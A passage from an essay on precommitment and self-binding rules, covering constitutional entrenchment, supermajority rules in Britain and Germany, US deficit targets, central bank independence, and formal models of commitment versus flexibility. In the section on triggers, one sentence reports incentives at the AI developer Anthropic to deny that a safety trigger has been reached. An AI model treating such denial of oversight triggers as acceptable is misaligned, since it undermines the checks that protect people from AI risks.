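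Events after the war partly support each reading. Congress had added harsher restrictions in 1918, including a ban on "disloyal" language about the government, and it repealed them within about three years, which looks like people recovering their judgment. But it kept the ban on obstructing recruitment under which Schenck was convicted, so at least some of the wartime view outlasted the war. The Court took until 1969 to protect advocacy of lawbreaking unless it is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. Because that change took fifty years and was made by different judges, it is hard to describe as the same people recovering from a panic.

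A judge's task also differs between the two readings. If she suspects panic, she can look at how quickly Congress acted and whether its members would have accepted their own reasons a year earlier. If the disagreement is sober, she has to decide which side is right about free speech. She may be good at that, but she can't claim to be doing only what the people told her to do.

### Binding other people

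P's doctors can tell him that he asked for the constraint, but a judge can't say that to a voter whose ancestors were enslaved in 1791 and had no part in ratification. The constraint on that voter needs a justification other than consent.

The political philosopher Samuel Freeman tries to preserve a form of consent. He argues that democracy is a kind of sovereignty before it is a kind of government. Citizens have equal authority to set up their institutions, and that equality includes certain equal basic rights as well as the vote. Free and equal people could therefore agree to let courts protect those rights against the legislature. On this account, judicial review limits one branch of government as part of the sovereign people's shared precommitment to one another's equal status.

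Freeman's argument improves on an appeal to the founders' signatures because it includes everyone. But it relies on what equal citizens could agree to, and P's doctors would struggle to justify their actions if they could show only that he might have signed. Equal citizens could also agree to trust parliament, as Waldron would. The constraint here rests on the fairness of its terms, and the imagined agreement is a way to test that fairness.

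Even real consent might not make a constitutional constraint democratic. Waldron points out that people could vote for an undemocratic policy without making it democratic. González-Ricoy (2013), in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*, tries to answer this objection on behalf of precommitment theories. Alemany instead defends rigid constitutions on openly paternalist grounds, which he thinks need not insult citizens. But when the founders protect later generations from themselves, the paternalism is no longer self-paternalism.

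Fairness, the protection of minorities and the need for stable procedure are the more promising grounds, and each covers only some clauses.

| Clause | Who bound whom | What could justify it now |
|---|---|---|
| No royal troops near the French legislature | An assembly bound a king | Legislators can't decide freely under military threat |
| A 67 percent vote to change property rights | A bare majority bound later majorities | Only a case that the property rules are themselves fair |
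| Free speech, even in wartime | Voters of 1791 bound later Congresses | Dissenters need protection, and voters need to hear them |
| Hungary's constitutional court | An assembly bound itself, then its successors | Consent at first, later the court's protection of rights |

Protecting minorities is the hardest of these grounds to apply consistently. The property owners in Elster's example are also a minority once everyone else can vote. Holmes complains that American liberals want firm limits on racist majorities but none on majorities that redistribute wealth, and he finds conservatives no more consistent. Someone who wants to protect racial minorities but not property owners has to explain why equal standing deserves a stronger guarantee than an estate. There are good explanations, but they concern equality and property, so a citizen could judge them without knowing what anyone decided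 in 1791.

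## Can a body bind itself while it keeps the power to change its rules?

Ulysses could not untie himself, but a parliament can usually undo a rule it has imposed on itself, because the majority that passed the rule can vote to repeal it. A company's board can likewise withdraw a safety policy it has published. Thomas Hobbes thought that a sovereign's own laws could not bind him at all, because "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound." Changing a constitution normally takes more than an ordinary vote, whether or not a constitution counts as self-binding, but most rules that a body makes for itself lack even that protection.

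Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, quotes Hobbes's remark and asks what could serve as Ulysses's ropes in politics. Lawyers tend to answer that courts can hold a government to its rules. But judges have no soldiers, so this answer doesn't explain why a popular president would obey them. The same question applies to any other institution that a body sets up to restrain itself.

### Unlimited power and the power to limit it

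The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished two kinds of unlimited power to make law, which Suber explains in *Self-Application*. A parliament with *continuing* sovereignty can pass any law at any time, except one that would permanently reduce its own power. A parliament with *self-embracing* sovereignty can also pass a law that permanently reduces its own power.

Suppose a parliament decrees that nobody may ever abolish trial by jury. The decree holds if parliament's sovereignty is self-embracing, but if it is continuing, next year's parliament can abolish juries by an ordinary vote. Suber similarly reads Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery as a claim that freedom is a continuing power.

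British lawyers have traditionally treated Parliament's sovereignty as continuing, which means that no Parliament can bind its successors. Hart, quoted in Doran's *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy* (2018), said that "no necessity of logic, still less of nature" dictates this rule. Israel shows that another rule is possible. In 1969 its Supreme Court stopped the government from acting on a party-funding law because the Knesset had passed it without the 61 votes that an earlier law required for departures from equal elections. The Knesset then passed it again with enough votes.

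The Danish jurist Alf Ross found a stranger difficulty in clauses that say how to amend a constitution. Suppose the present clause requires three quarters of the states to ratify an amendment, and the states want to lower this to two thirds:

1. An amendment is valid if and only if three quarters of the states ratify it.
2. Three quarters of the states have ratified a new amendment clause.
3. So the new clause is valid, and an amendment is valid if and only if two thirds of the states ratify it.

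The conclusion contradicts the first premise. Ross held that this can't happen in a valid argument, so an amendment clause can't authorise its own replacement. The obvious reply is that the old and new clauses are never in force at the same time. But the new clause gets its authority from the old one, so a Rossian can answer that the argument still needs both.

Suber thinks the obvious replies fail to resolve the paradox, but that the paradox makes no difference to the law. He counts 47 American states that have amended their own amendment clauses, and no court has struck down any of these changes. In his view, law is whatever people accept as law. If officials had accepted Ross's argument instead, an amendment clause would be a very effective way for a body to bind itself, since nobody could lawfully change the clause.

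### Can a legislature entrench a statute?

Most American legal scholars say that one Congress can't bind the next. Posner and Vermeule (2002) disagree in *Legislative Entrenchment*. They imagine a statute that bans bicycles from the park and requires a two-thirds majority to repeal the ban. A later majority could get round this by repealing the two-thirds requirement first and then the ban. To prevent that, Congress can require a two-thirds majority to repeal either the ban or the requirement itself.

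A later majority might still evade an entrenched statute by renaming the park, or by deciding that any bicycle made after 1900 is a "shmicycle". Posner and Vermeule answer that officials have to detect evasions of every kind of law, including tax law. They also argue that entrenchment can be useful, because an entrenched promise to repay could get a government the cheaper loans that Holmes mentioned, and Congress could set a higher threshold for subjects on which majorities are likely to exploit minorities.

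The main reply is that every legislature has the same authority as its predecessors. FindLaw's *Can the Senate Bind Itself So That Only a Supermajority Can Change* suggests that if the Supreme Court agreed to consider the question, it would reject the Senate's 67-vote requirement for changing its rules on this ground. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013) quotes John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, who argue that an entrenched statute would work exactly like a constitutional amendment, which the US constitution allows only through a much harder procedure.

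Posner and Vermeule respond that entrenched statutes are weaker than amendments, because they can't override the constitution and an amendment could still overturn them. They add that if each legislature may bind the next, all of them have the same formal authority. Nobody objects when Congress writes an expiry date into a law, even though a later Congress must then act to keep it.

Posner and Vermeule's most interesting argument compares a two-thirds voting rule to gravel. A legislature that wants to keep bicycles out of the park could replace the smooth paths with gravel. A later majority that can't afford to repave is then as stuck as one that can't get a two-thirds vote. Since the gravel is lawful, they ask why the voting rule shouldn't be. But a majority willing to spend the money can always repave on its own, whereas under the voting rule it also needs the consent of people who disagree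 with it.

Doran thinks the dispute has little practical importance. The constitution lets each house of Congress determine its own procedures, so if a later Congress ignores an entrenching clause and treats its own bill as valid, the bill is valid. An earlier Congress can therefore bind a later one only as far as the later one treats itself as bound. In 2011, for example, Congress capped part of its spending for ten years, then relaxed the caps in 2013, 2015 and 2018. Doran calls this soft entrenchment, which hinders a later majority without forbidding it anything.

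### What release costs

A body that can't make release impossible can still make it difficult, or give someone else a say in it. The table lists six ways of doing this, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Device | Who must agree to release | What release costs |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The body itself | Criticism |
| A duty to give reasons | The body itself | A written case that opponents can attack |
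| Delay | The body, at a later date | Time, and the risk that support fades |
| Supermajority | Some of the body's minority | Concessions to that minority |
| Approval by a second body | People outside the body | A second negotiation |
| Transfer to an outsider | The outsider, or whoever can take the power back | Persuading the outsider, or openly removing its powers |

The first two devices, a duty to give reasons and a delay, leave the decision with the same people. Under Britain's *Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011*, a prime minister who wanted to move polling day had to give Parliament a statement of the reasons. Opponents could then check the reasons, but even poor reasons would have satisfied the duty. A delay requires the same people to want release on two separate occasions. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013) mentions similar hurdles, such as compulsory hearings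 and limits on when a bill may come up, and notes that nobody considers all of them improper.

If changing a rule requires a two-thirds supermajority, a government with 55 seats in a chamber of 100 needs 12 more votes, and the members who supply them can ask for something in return. Requiring a second body's approval adds a further constraint only if that body answers to different people. If the same party controls both chambers, the second negotiation may be short.

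Members of Congress handed the choice of which military bases to close to an independent commission. They might all agree that some bases had to close, but each expected to give in to voters at home if the list included a base in their own district. Levinson and Sachs (2015) include such transfers of power, to courts, agencies or international bodies, among the ways to entrench a policy without formally barring its repeal.

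This ranking assumes that nobody can bypass the device. A two-thirds rule that a simple majority can repeal only delays the majority and draws public attention to its decision, as happened in Britain.

### Two-thirds rules in Britain and Germany

Before 2011, a British prime minister could in practice choose the date of a general election. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats, who had just formed a coalition, gave up this power partly to reassure each other that the government would last. Their Act allowed an early election only if two thirds of all MPs (434, according to the Institute for Government's *Fixed-term Parliaments Act*) voted for one, or if the Commons passed a motion of no confidence and no new government won its confidence within 14 days.

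The two-thirds rule did not stop Theresa May from calling an early election in 2017. The opposition agreed to it, and the motion passed by 522 votes to 13, according to the House of Commons Library. In the autumn of 2019 Boris Johnson, who had no majority, tried three times to get the required 434 votes and failed. His government then introduced a short bill that set an election for 12 December. The bill needed only a simple majority, because nothing in the 2011 Act required a larger one to override it.

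The bill passed its final Commons vote by 438 to 20, enough to meet the old rule too. The opposition had stopped resisting an election, and a bill had the advantage of fixing the date, which Johnson would otherwise have recommended himself. So the rule did delay him by nearly two months and gave his opponents some influence over the terms.

This may not have been a lapse. The prime minister's wish for an election at a convenient moment is a weak reason for it, since the Act's makers had foreseen such a wish. But Parliament would neither support the government's main policy nor replace the government, which is a better reason and one they might have accepted. The repeal in 2022 looks more like a considered correction. The Conservatives had promised it in their manifesto, as The Week's *What is the Fixed-term Parliaments Act?* reports, and so had Labour. Parliament passed it more than two years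 after the deadlock ended. But the repeal also returned a useful power to the party that proposed it.

Germany's debt brake had much better protection. Since 2009 the constitution had limited the federal government's structural borrowing, meaning borrowing adjusted for the state of the economy, to 0.35 percent of national output. Changing that limit required a two-thirds majority in both the Bundestag, the elected lower house, and the Bundesrat, which represents the states.

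In February 2025 the Christian Democrats under Friedrich Merz won an election after campaigning to keep the debt brake. Within weeks they and the Social Democrats proposed loosening it. According to Eunews, they hurried because the far-right AfD and the Left would hold 216 of the 630 seats in the new Bundestag, due to meet on 25 March. The other 414 members would be six short of the two thirds needed to change the brake. The two parties therefore put the proposal to the old Bundestag, which was still in office.

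Even there, they needed the Greens, who at first refused. Noerr's *Bundestag approves exemption from the debt brake for defence spending* (2025) describes the changes made to the bill to win them over, including a wider exemption from the brake. Opponents asked the Constitutional Court to stop the special session, but the vote went ahead on 18 March. OSW (2025), a Polish research centre, reports that 512 of the 733 members voted in favour, 23 more than necessary. Three days later the Bundesrat approved the change with 53 of its 69 votes. Defence spending above 1 percent of output no longer counted toward the limit, and a separate fund could borrow 500 billion euros for infrastructure and climate projects.

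The defence exemption can reasonably be called a correction. Russia's invasion of Ukraine was new evidence, and a cautious legislator in 2009 would probably have accepted a major war in Europe as a reason to borrow. The infrastructure fund is harder to defend as a correction. Roads and bridges wear out predictably, and a wish to pay for them with debt is just what the legislators who wrote the brake expected from later politicians. Christian Lindner, leader of the liberal FDP, warned that future generations would bear the burden (DW, 2025). Supporters could answer that those generations will also use the roads and bridges.

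The timing looks bad because Merz's allies asked a parliament that voters had just replaced to pass a change the new one would probably have refused. But the parties behind the change also held almost two thirds of the new seats. By hurrying, they avoided a blocking minority made up of the AfD, which wanted to keep the debt brake, and the Left, which opposed the military spending.

### Deficit targets in Washington

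The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 threatened Congress with a penalty instead of requiring extra votes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002*, the Act did not itself reduce the deficit but set a lower limit on it each year. If Congress missed the limit, an executive order would cancel spending. The original schedule called for a balanced budget in fiscal 1991.

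In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down the automatic cuts because the Act gave the job of calculating them to an official whom Congress could remove. Congress then aimed for a 1987 deficit of $154 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Balanced Budget Proves Elusive*. The target was $144 billion, but the law allowed a miss of up to $10 billion.

In 1987 Congress restored the automatic cuts and moved the deadline for balancing the budget to 1993. It also raised the deficit target for fiscal 1988 from $108 billion to $144 billion, the figure it had originally set for the year before. This is the clearest lapse among the four cases, because Congress knew in 1985 that cutting the deficit would hurt, and no recession or war since then justified easing off.

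Congress also found ways to meet the targets on paper. The Los Angeles Times (1989) described one-time savings and other gimmicks that let borrowing continue. Senator Hollings complained that Congress was using the law "as a shield to hide behind". Such a rule can do more harm than no rule, because politicians who appear to comply face fewer complaints about the deficit.

The change in 1990 is harder to classify. It came when the targets again required enormous cuts, which suggests another escape. But the bill that replaced them with caps on annually approved spending and a requirement to pay for new tax cuts and benefits did reduce the deficit. Congress had also learned that a deficit depends on growth and interest rates as well as on votes, so a fixed target can require deeper cuts because of a recession Congress didn't cause. The 1990 conference report quoted in Budget Counsel (2017) let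 the president adjust the later targets for revised economic estimates. Congress's acceptance of real cuts while changing the rule is better evidence of a correction than any economic argument for the change.

### Handing interest rates to a central bank

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a government may need binding even if its judgment never gets worse. Suppose a finance minister promises zero inflation, and workers and firms then agree on wages for the year. Once they have, she can raise employment by letting prices rise faster than they expected. Let her payoff be

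4 × (actual inflation − expected inflation) − (actual inflation)² / 2.

Each extra point of inflation brings her a benefit of 4, and the harm from the next point grows with the rate she has already reached. So she does best at 4 percent, whatever people expected.

| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| People believe her and she keeps her promise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| People believe her and she breaks it | 0 | 4 | 8 |
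| People don't believe her and she inflates | 4 | 4 | −8 |
| People don't believe her but she keeps it | 4 | 0 | −16 |

Workers can do this calculation too, so they expect 4 percent inflation, and she ends up with inflation and no extra jobs. She wants the same things throughout the year, but the workers have already committed themselves by the time she acts. If she could bind herself to zero inflation beforehand, her payoff would be 0 instead of −8.

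Kydland and Prescott favoured simple rules that were slow to change, and suggested a two-year wait before new ones took effect. Many countries instead delegated control of interest rates to a central bank whose governors don't need to win elections. Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. The economist Adam Posen objected that banks and other lenders who dislike inflation may cause both the independence and the low inflation.

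How firmly delegation binds depends on who can take the power back. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the Treasury sets the inflation target and can direct interest rates itself in extreme economic circumstances, though its order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it. Parliament could also repeal the Act by simple majority. The European Central Bank's independence rests on a treaty that can be changed only if every EU member state agrees. Overriding either bank in a financial collapse might correct a mistake, but overriding it just before an election would be giving in to the temptation that Kydland and Prescott described.

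### Why keep a rule one could change?

The Bank of England kept its independence for decades although a simple majority could have ended it, and the table helps to explain why. A minister who breaks her promise gains 8 this year, but if nobody believes her afterwards, she gets −8 instead of 0 in every later year. Breaking the promise therefore leaves her worse off if she expects to stay in office and cares about the future. Reputation can enforce a promise in this way without a court, but it fails when the person deciding will leave office before the losses come. A minister about to retire keeps the 8 and leaves the losses to her successor.

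For a breach to damage reputation, people also have to notice it. Everybody in Britain could see that Johnson was getting around the two-thirds rule, but few American voters could tell whether a one-time saving had really reduced the deficit. A crude rule with one number may therefore bind better than a subtle one, even if the subtle one describes good policy more accurately.

People also have to act together to punish a government, and a voter has little reason to try unless she expects others to join her. A clear rule helps because everyone knows in advance what counts as going too far. Under the notwithstanding clause, Canadian legislatures can vote by simple majority to keep a law in force despite certain constitutional rights. Dorf on Law's *California's Majoritarian Difficulty* (2008) observed that a strong custom nevertheless made this power very hard to use.

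The custom has weakened since then. Quebec used the clause in 2019 to protect a ban on religious symbols for many public employees. Ontario used it in 2022 to impose a contract on school support staff, but unions threatened a general strike and the province repealed the law within two weeks. The unions could punish the breach because they were already organised. Quebec's ban was popular with the majority, and the people it hurt most were a minority without the unions' power to retaliate.

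James Madison thought that written limits alone were "parchment barriers", and that a constitution should give power to people whose own interests would lead them to defend it. Levinson adds that those people must keep their positions, which their opponents may try to abolish. Both conditions can be met when the threat is one ambitious leader or one party, as they were in 2025, when the Greens had seats that nobody could take away before the vote. They are much harder to meet when the whole country is frightened, because everyone who might have objected would then vote to lift the limit. Madison told Jefferson that if a rebellion alarmed the people as well as the government, "no written prohibitions on earth" would stop them from suspending the right to challenge detention in court.

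## What does a rigid commitment cost when the future was not foreseen?

Madison feared that frightened people would sweep a written limit aside, but a limit that holds can also do harm. Elster quotes Spinoza on the Persian kings, who could not repeal their own laws. Spinoza cites Daniel 6, in which King Darius decrees that for thirty days anyone who prays to any god or man but him will be thrown to the lions. His officials had proposed the decree to trap Daniel, a minister they envied, and Darius did not foresee that it would be used against him. When they catch Daniel praying, the king spends the rest of the day trying to save him, until the officials remind him that nobody can change a Persian decree. Daniel survives only by a miracle.

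In Strotz's model, nothing unexpected happens between the consumer's plan and his choice, so a rigid commitment does him no harm. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) observe in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* that the best commitment in such models removes every later choice. They and other economists then studied cases where the person binding herself also expects to learn something before she chooses. Binding still protects her from lapses, but it also blocks some deviations that would have been right.

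### When binding beats discretion

Let *p* be the chance that deviating from the plan will turn out to be right. Let *L* be the loss from an unjustified lapse and *G* the gain from a justified deviation. Suppose that an unbound person would deviate either way. Binding then saves her *L* with probability 1 − *p* and costs her *G* with probability *p*, so it beats discretion when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *pG*.

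If *L* and *G* are both 5, she should bind herself only if *p* is below 0.5. But even a rare emergency can make binding the worse choice if it is big enough. If *L* stays at 5, *p* is 0.05 and *G* is 200, binding prevents an average loss of 4.75 but causes an average loss of 10.

Now add an override, a procedure by which someone may release her. Suppose it grants release in a share *s* of justified cases and a share *f* of unjustified ones. Compared with discretion, the commitment is worth

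(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*L* − *p*(1 − *s*)*G*.

The table keeps *L* and *G* at 5 and uses a fairly good override, with *s* at 0.8 and *f* at 0.1. Discretion is worth 0 throughout.

| Chance that deviating is right (*p*) | Rigid binding | Binding with an override |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 2.85 |
| 0.6 | −1 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | −4 | −0.45 |

When *p* is 0.6, rigid binding produces a net loss of 1, while binding with the override produces a net gain of 1.2. But the override improves on rigid binding only when *p* is above about 0.11. For Ulysses's crew, *p* was well below that, so they were right not to hear appeals. When *p* is above about 0.82, even binding with the override is worse than leaving her free.

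These figures assume that she would resist none of her lapses unaided. If she would have resisted half of them, binding saves only half as much, which is enough to make discretion better than rigid binding when *p* is 0.4. The formula also ignores the burden of the ropes and the override, and any delay while someone considers her request. It adds up average gains and losses, which may be a mistake if a single lapse could kill her. It also assumes that having an override doesn't change anyone's behaviour.

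It also assumes she can estimate *p*, though she can't include events she hasn't thought of. Someone binding herself has usually thought harder about the temptation than about the ways her plan could go wrong, so her estimate is probably too low. The error matters more in a long commitment. If each year brings a 3 percent chance of an event that makes the rule a bad one, the chance of at least one is 26 percent over ten years and 78 percent over fifty.

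### How much freedom should a rule leave?

Instead of choosing between ropes and freedom, a person can forbid some options and leave the rest open. Amador and colleagues worked out which options to forbid when she has a fixed sum to divide between spending now, *c*, and saving for later, *k*. Her need for money now, *θ*, varies, and only she will observe it. When planning, she wants to maximise

*θU*(*c*) + *W*(*k*),

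where *U* and *W* are the values she gets from spending and saving. When the time comes, she will maximise *θU*(*c*) + *βW*(*k*) instead, where *β* is below 1, as in the beta-delta model. If outsiders could verify her need, she could sign a contract that set her savings for each level of it, and temptation would do no damage. Because they can't, any freedom she leaves herself for real needs is also freedom to overspend.

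Suppose she has 100, her need is equally likely to be any value between 0.5 and 1.5, *β* is 0.8, and the values of spending and saving are both logarithmic. The best rule is then to save at least 44 and spend or save the rest as she likes.

| Need | Savings she would plan | Savings if free | Savings under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 | 62 | 62 |
| 1 | 50 | 44 | 44 |
| 1.5 | 40 | 35 | 44 |

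When her need is low, the rule lets her overspend a little. When her need is at its highest, the rule prevents a justified deviation by making her save 44, although she would have planned to save only 40. Without the rule, she would save 5 too little, which by her own planning standards is slightly worse than saving 4 too much.

The minimum works because no possible need would justify the highest spending. When her need is 1, she spends what her planning self would spend at a need of 1.25, which is a possible need. When her need is 1.5, she spends what her planning self would spend at 1.875, which is higher than her need ever gets.

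The stronger the temptation, the less freedom the best rule allows. If *β* falls to 0.5 in this example, the best rule is to save exactly 50 whatever happens. So the case for rigidity depends on how strong the temptation is compared with how much real needs vary. When needs vary widely and temptation is mild, a rigid rule wastes a lot of useful information.

A simple minimum isn't always the best rule. Amador and colleagues prove that it is best if and only if

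*F*(*θ*) + (1 − *β*)*θf*(*θ*)

increases with *θ* up to the need at which the minimum starts to bind. Here *F*(*θ*) is the chance that her need is *θ* or less, and *f*(*θ*) is its density, or how common needs close to *θ* are. Roughly, higher needs mustn't become rare too quickly. With *β* at 0.8, a 1 percent rise in need may reduce the density by up to 6 percent. If the condition fails, she can do better by also forbidding some amounts in the middle of the range.

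Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of that paper's other results. They showed that the best contract can include "money-burning", which makes the person bound by it waste some of her money, even when her need is at its highest. A wasteful penalty can therefore be worthwhile, because it makes extra spending less attractive to someone who is only tempted.

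### Charging for release

In 1992 the political scientist Susanne Lohmann had already studied a commitment with a penalty for breaking it, a model she summarises in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (2003). A government hands monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but it can still dismiss or overrule him if it accepts some political damage. Suppose that damage is 10. If the banker's policy harms the government by 6, it puts up with him. If a severe recession raises the harm to 25, it would rather overrule him. The banker knows this, so he eases policy until the harm is down to 10, and the government never dismisses or overrules him. He departs from his preferred policy only in extreme conditions.

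Someone's willingness to pay a price for release shows how badly she wants it, but not whether she should have it. A price works if emergencies matter more to her at the time than temptations do. P, when manic, might pay any price to leave hospital. A price of 10 also blocks a justified deviation worth 8. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, argue that this sort of loss is a key reason governments hesitate to make strong commitments.

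It would be better to penalize only unjustified releases, and Lohmann thinks a well-informed audience can do this. From 1973 the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, announced an annual target for money supply growth and regularly missed it. Each time it explained why to the economists, bankers and wage negotiators who followed the targets, and its reputation didn't suffer. When the French government tied the franc to the German mark, its audience was the whole electorate. German reunification later gave France a good reason to break the link, but Lohmann doubted that voters would listen to the explanation. In the formula, an expert audience gives a high *s*, but it may not keep *f* low, because a small group of specialists can't impose much of a penalty.

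Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, shows how an exit can do damage before anyone uses it. His government has fixed its exchange rate and can devalue at a political cost. If workers expect a devaluation, they ask for higher wages to protect themselves. Higher wages put people out of work, and unemployment makes devaluing more attractive. In a simplified version, the government gains

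(*e* + *k* + *u*)²

by devaluing, where *e* is the devaluation that workers expect, *k* is a standing shortfall in employment and *u* is this year's shock. Let the political cost be 10, and let *k* and *u* both be 1. If workers expect no devaluation, the gain is 4 and the government keeps its promise. If they expect a devaluation of 2, the gain is 16 and it devalues.

The shock is the same in both cases. Obstfeld concludes that a well-designed escape clause can improve on a permanently fixed rate in principle, but may also lead to something far worse. A country can suffer high wages and unemployment for years without ever devaluing. This is a serious objection to the override formula wherever other people act on their expectations about whether the exit will be used. The objection is much weaker for Rachel's run or P's directive, because nobody sets wages based on whether they expect P to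 get out.

### Why the exceptions won't fit on a list

It is worth writing justified exceptions into a commitment, but they cover only situations that the person making it has imagined. Anna's promise could allow for a ruinous mortgage, for example, and Rachel's contract could excuse a twisted ankle.

Lohmann calls the rest "deep uncertainty". Her examples include German reunification and the Asian currency crisis, which the designers of monetary rules had not predicted. Economists' understanding of the economy also changes, so a rule may rest on a theory that later turns out to be wrong. Nobody could have listed that as an exception, since anyone who knew the theory was wrong would have written a different rule. The people in an institution also don't behave quite as its designer expected. Halac and Yared similarly point out that fiscal constitutions can't prescribe a policy for every shock.

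A generally worded exception covers more situations. Lohmann imagines telling a central bank to keep inflation at 2 percent unless a different rate is justified by circumstances such as recessions, bank runs, natural disasters, war "and much besides". But "much besides" could also include helping the government win an election. Any exception can be used to excuse the lapse that the binder foresaw, and a broader exception makes this easier.

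The formula gives some idea of when this reply is right. An earlier section described an enforcer who wanted the commitment to end, and who accepted the reasons of 80 percent of unimpaired people and 70 percent of impaired ones. With *p* at 0.3, rigid binding is worth 2, but the commitment is worth only 0.75 if she controls the override. If she accepted the reasons of only 10 percent of impaired people, it would be worth 2.85. So the objection is a good one against exceptions that the tempted party or her friends can interpret, but it is weaker where someone else can check the claim.

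Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, analyse rules that allow such checks. Their agent knows more than the principal who sets the rule but wants to spend too much, and an audit can reveal what he knows, at a cost. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent may spend any amount up to the limit without an audit. If his needs exceed the limit by enough, he can ask for an audit and spend what those needs justify. Auditing everyone is never best, however cheap it is. When audits cost more, it can be better to audit only claims in the middle range and let the highest spenders go unchecked, but the principal must then stick to decisions that look wasteful afterwards. If she can't, and auditing is worth doing at all, a threshold with an escape clause is again the best rule.

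Trade agreements work in much the same way. Members of the World Trade Organization may choose any tariff below an agreed cap but must show special circumstances to exceed it (Beshkar and Bond, 2017, *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*).

Germany's borrowing limit also has an escape clause. Halac and Yared report that until 2010 the clause applied to a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", which could describe almost any bad year. It now covers natural disasters and unusual emergencies that are outside the government's control and badly affect its finances. Parliament must approve its use and adopt a plan to repay the money.

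The narrower wording didn't remove the temptation to use emergency borrowing for other purposes. The drafters hadn't specifically predicted the pandemic, but it was a real emergency and their clause allowed for it, so parliament authorised emergency borrowing in 2021. The next government moved 60 billion euros of the unused authority into a climate fund. The Constitutional Court struck down that transfer in November 2023.

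An audit can confirm that a flood happened, but someone must still decide whether an event no one had thought of is the kind of event the clause was meant to cover. The enforcer must then judge, once again, what the person who made the commitment would have accepted at the time.

### Breaking the ropes, or slipping out of them

Elster came to doubt whether constitutions are really self-binding, and in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (2003) he also questions the usual view of precommitment as a calm decision that prevents emotional ones. If someone was angry or frightened when she made the rule, a later wish to drop it is more likely to be right, so *p* is higher than she thinks.

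Elster also warns that binding a society too tightly can backfire. He quotes Alexis de Tocqueville, who sat on the committee that drafted the French constitution of 1848. Tocqueville thought it safer to make orderly change easy than to try to make a form of government last for ever. He compared the French to lunatics who should not be tied up, in case the ropes enrage them.

The constitution that France adopted in 1848 barred a president from serving two terms in a row, and amending it required three quarters of the assembly's votes. In July 1851 an amendment to let Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte stand again won a majority, 446 votes to 278, but fell well short of three quarters. In December he seized power by force. He might have done so even if the amendment had passed, and it is reasonable to limit presidents who want to stay in office. But the rule blocked a change that most of the assembly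 had voted for, and it still failed to protect the constitution.

Lohmann takes her remedy for this danger from engineering. A *Sollbruchstelle* is a part designed to break under stress, so that the rest of the machine survives and repairs are cheap. By her account, the gold standard had no such part, and countries suffered badly when they left it. The German central banking system went through major changes in 1957 and 1992 after long political fights, with no disruption to the economy.

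A rule can also fail when people follow its wording but defeat its purpose. Elster gives the example of India, where parliament has regularly amended the constitution in response to the supreme court striking down laws as unconstitutional. Austria's parliament has done the same. Elster says these practices conform perfectly to the constitution but violate constitutionalism, which requires constitutional change to be slower than ordinary politics.

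A person who can openly ask for release from a commitment has less need to look for a loophole, whereas one who faces an absolute ban and has a pressing reason to break it will look for one in the wording. She may be right to evade it, as Darius would have been if he had found a flaw in the decree. But once people have learned to get round a rule for a good cause, they can do the same for a bad one, without anyone checking their reasons.

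### Denying that the trigger has been reached

Some triggers, such as a level of danger at which work must stop, have unwelcome consequences. The people who decide whether such a trigger has been reached therefore have a reason to say that it hasn't.

A commitment to a stricter response can protect people less, because those bound by it may deny that the response is due. Suppose the managers of a chemical plant have promised to shut it down, at a cost of 20, if a leak passes a certain level. If they deny a leak, they have a one in four chance of being caught and paying a penalty of 40. Denial costs them 10 on average, so managers who look only at costs will deny the leak. They would have reported it if they had promised a partial shutdown costing 8. If the partial shutdown prevents 60 percent of the harm, that promise protects the neighbours better than the stricter one, unless managers would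 admit to more than 60 percent of leaks under the stricter one.

The managers can usually deny that a trigger has been met without lying. They can put off the measurement, choose a less sensitive instrument or treat an ambiguous reading as a fault in the equipment. They can also decline to reach a conclusion. American law bars most aid to a government after a military coup removes the country's elected leader. When Egypt's army removed President Mohamed Morsi in July 2013, the Obama administration announced that it didn't have to decide whether this had been a coup, and it made no decision. Holden Karnofsky, who works at the AI developer Anthropic, has reported incentives there to deny that a trigger has been met.

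Some of the people involved will sincerely believe what they say, because Holton's judgment shift tends to occur in close calls, such as a reading near the threshold.

Audits are harder to arrange for triggers than for escape clauses. Someone who wants to use an escape clause has to ask for it, so the auditor knows where to look. Managers who deny a leak make no such request, so an outsider must inspect the plant at fixed times, or whenever the outsider chooses, and must be able to declare without the managers' agreement that the trigger has been reached.

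Drafting the trigger poses the same problem as drafting an exception. A precise trigger, such as a number on a particular gauge, is hard to deny but may miss a danger that shows up elsewhere. A broad one, such as "any serious risk to the neighbours", covers dangers nobody has imagined but gives the managers more to argue about.

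## Is a mandatory delay enough?

A required wait does less harm than a ban when the plan turns out to be wrong, because the person can still do everything she wanted once the wait ends. Suppose Nora writes a resignation letter whenever she loses her temper at work, and regrets it by the weekend. She asks her brother to keep any such letter for three days and then ask her whether she still wants to send it. He must refuse if she demands it back sooner, so this is a small Ulysses contract. But because the wait is fixed, he never has to judge whether she is furious or has good reasons to leave.

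The arrangement works only if her anger fades while she can still resign. That is very likely here, since she can resign just as well next week. If another firm had offered her a job and wanted an answer by tomorrow, a three-day wait would have the same effect as turning the offer down.

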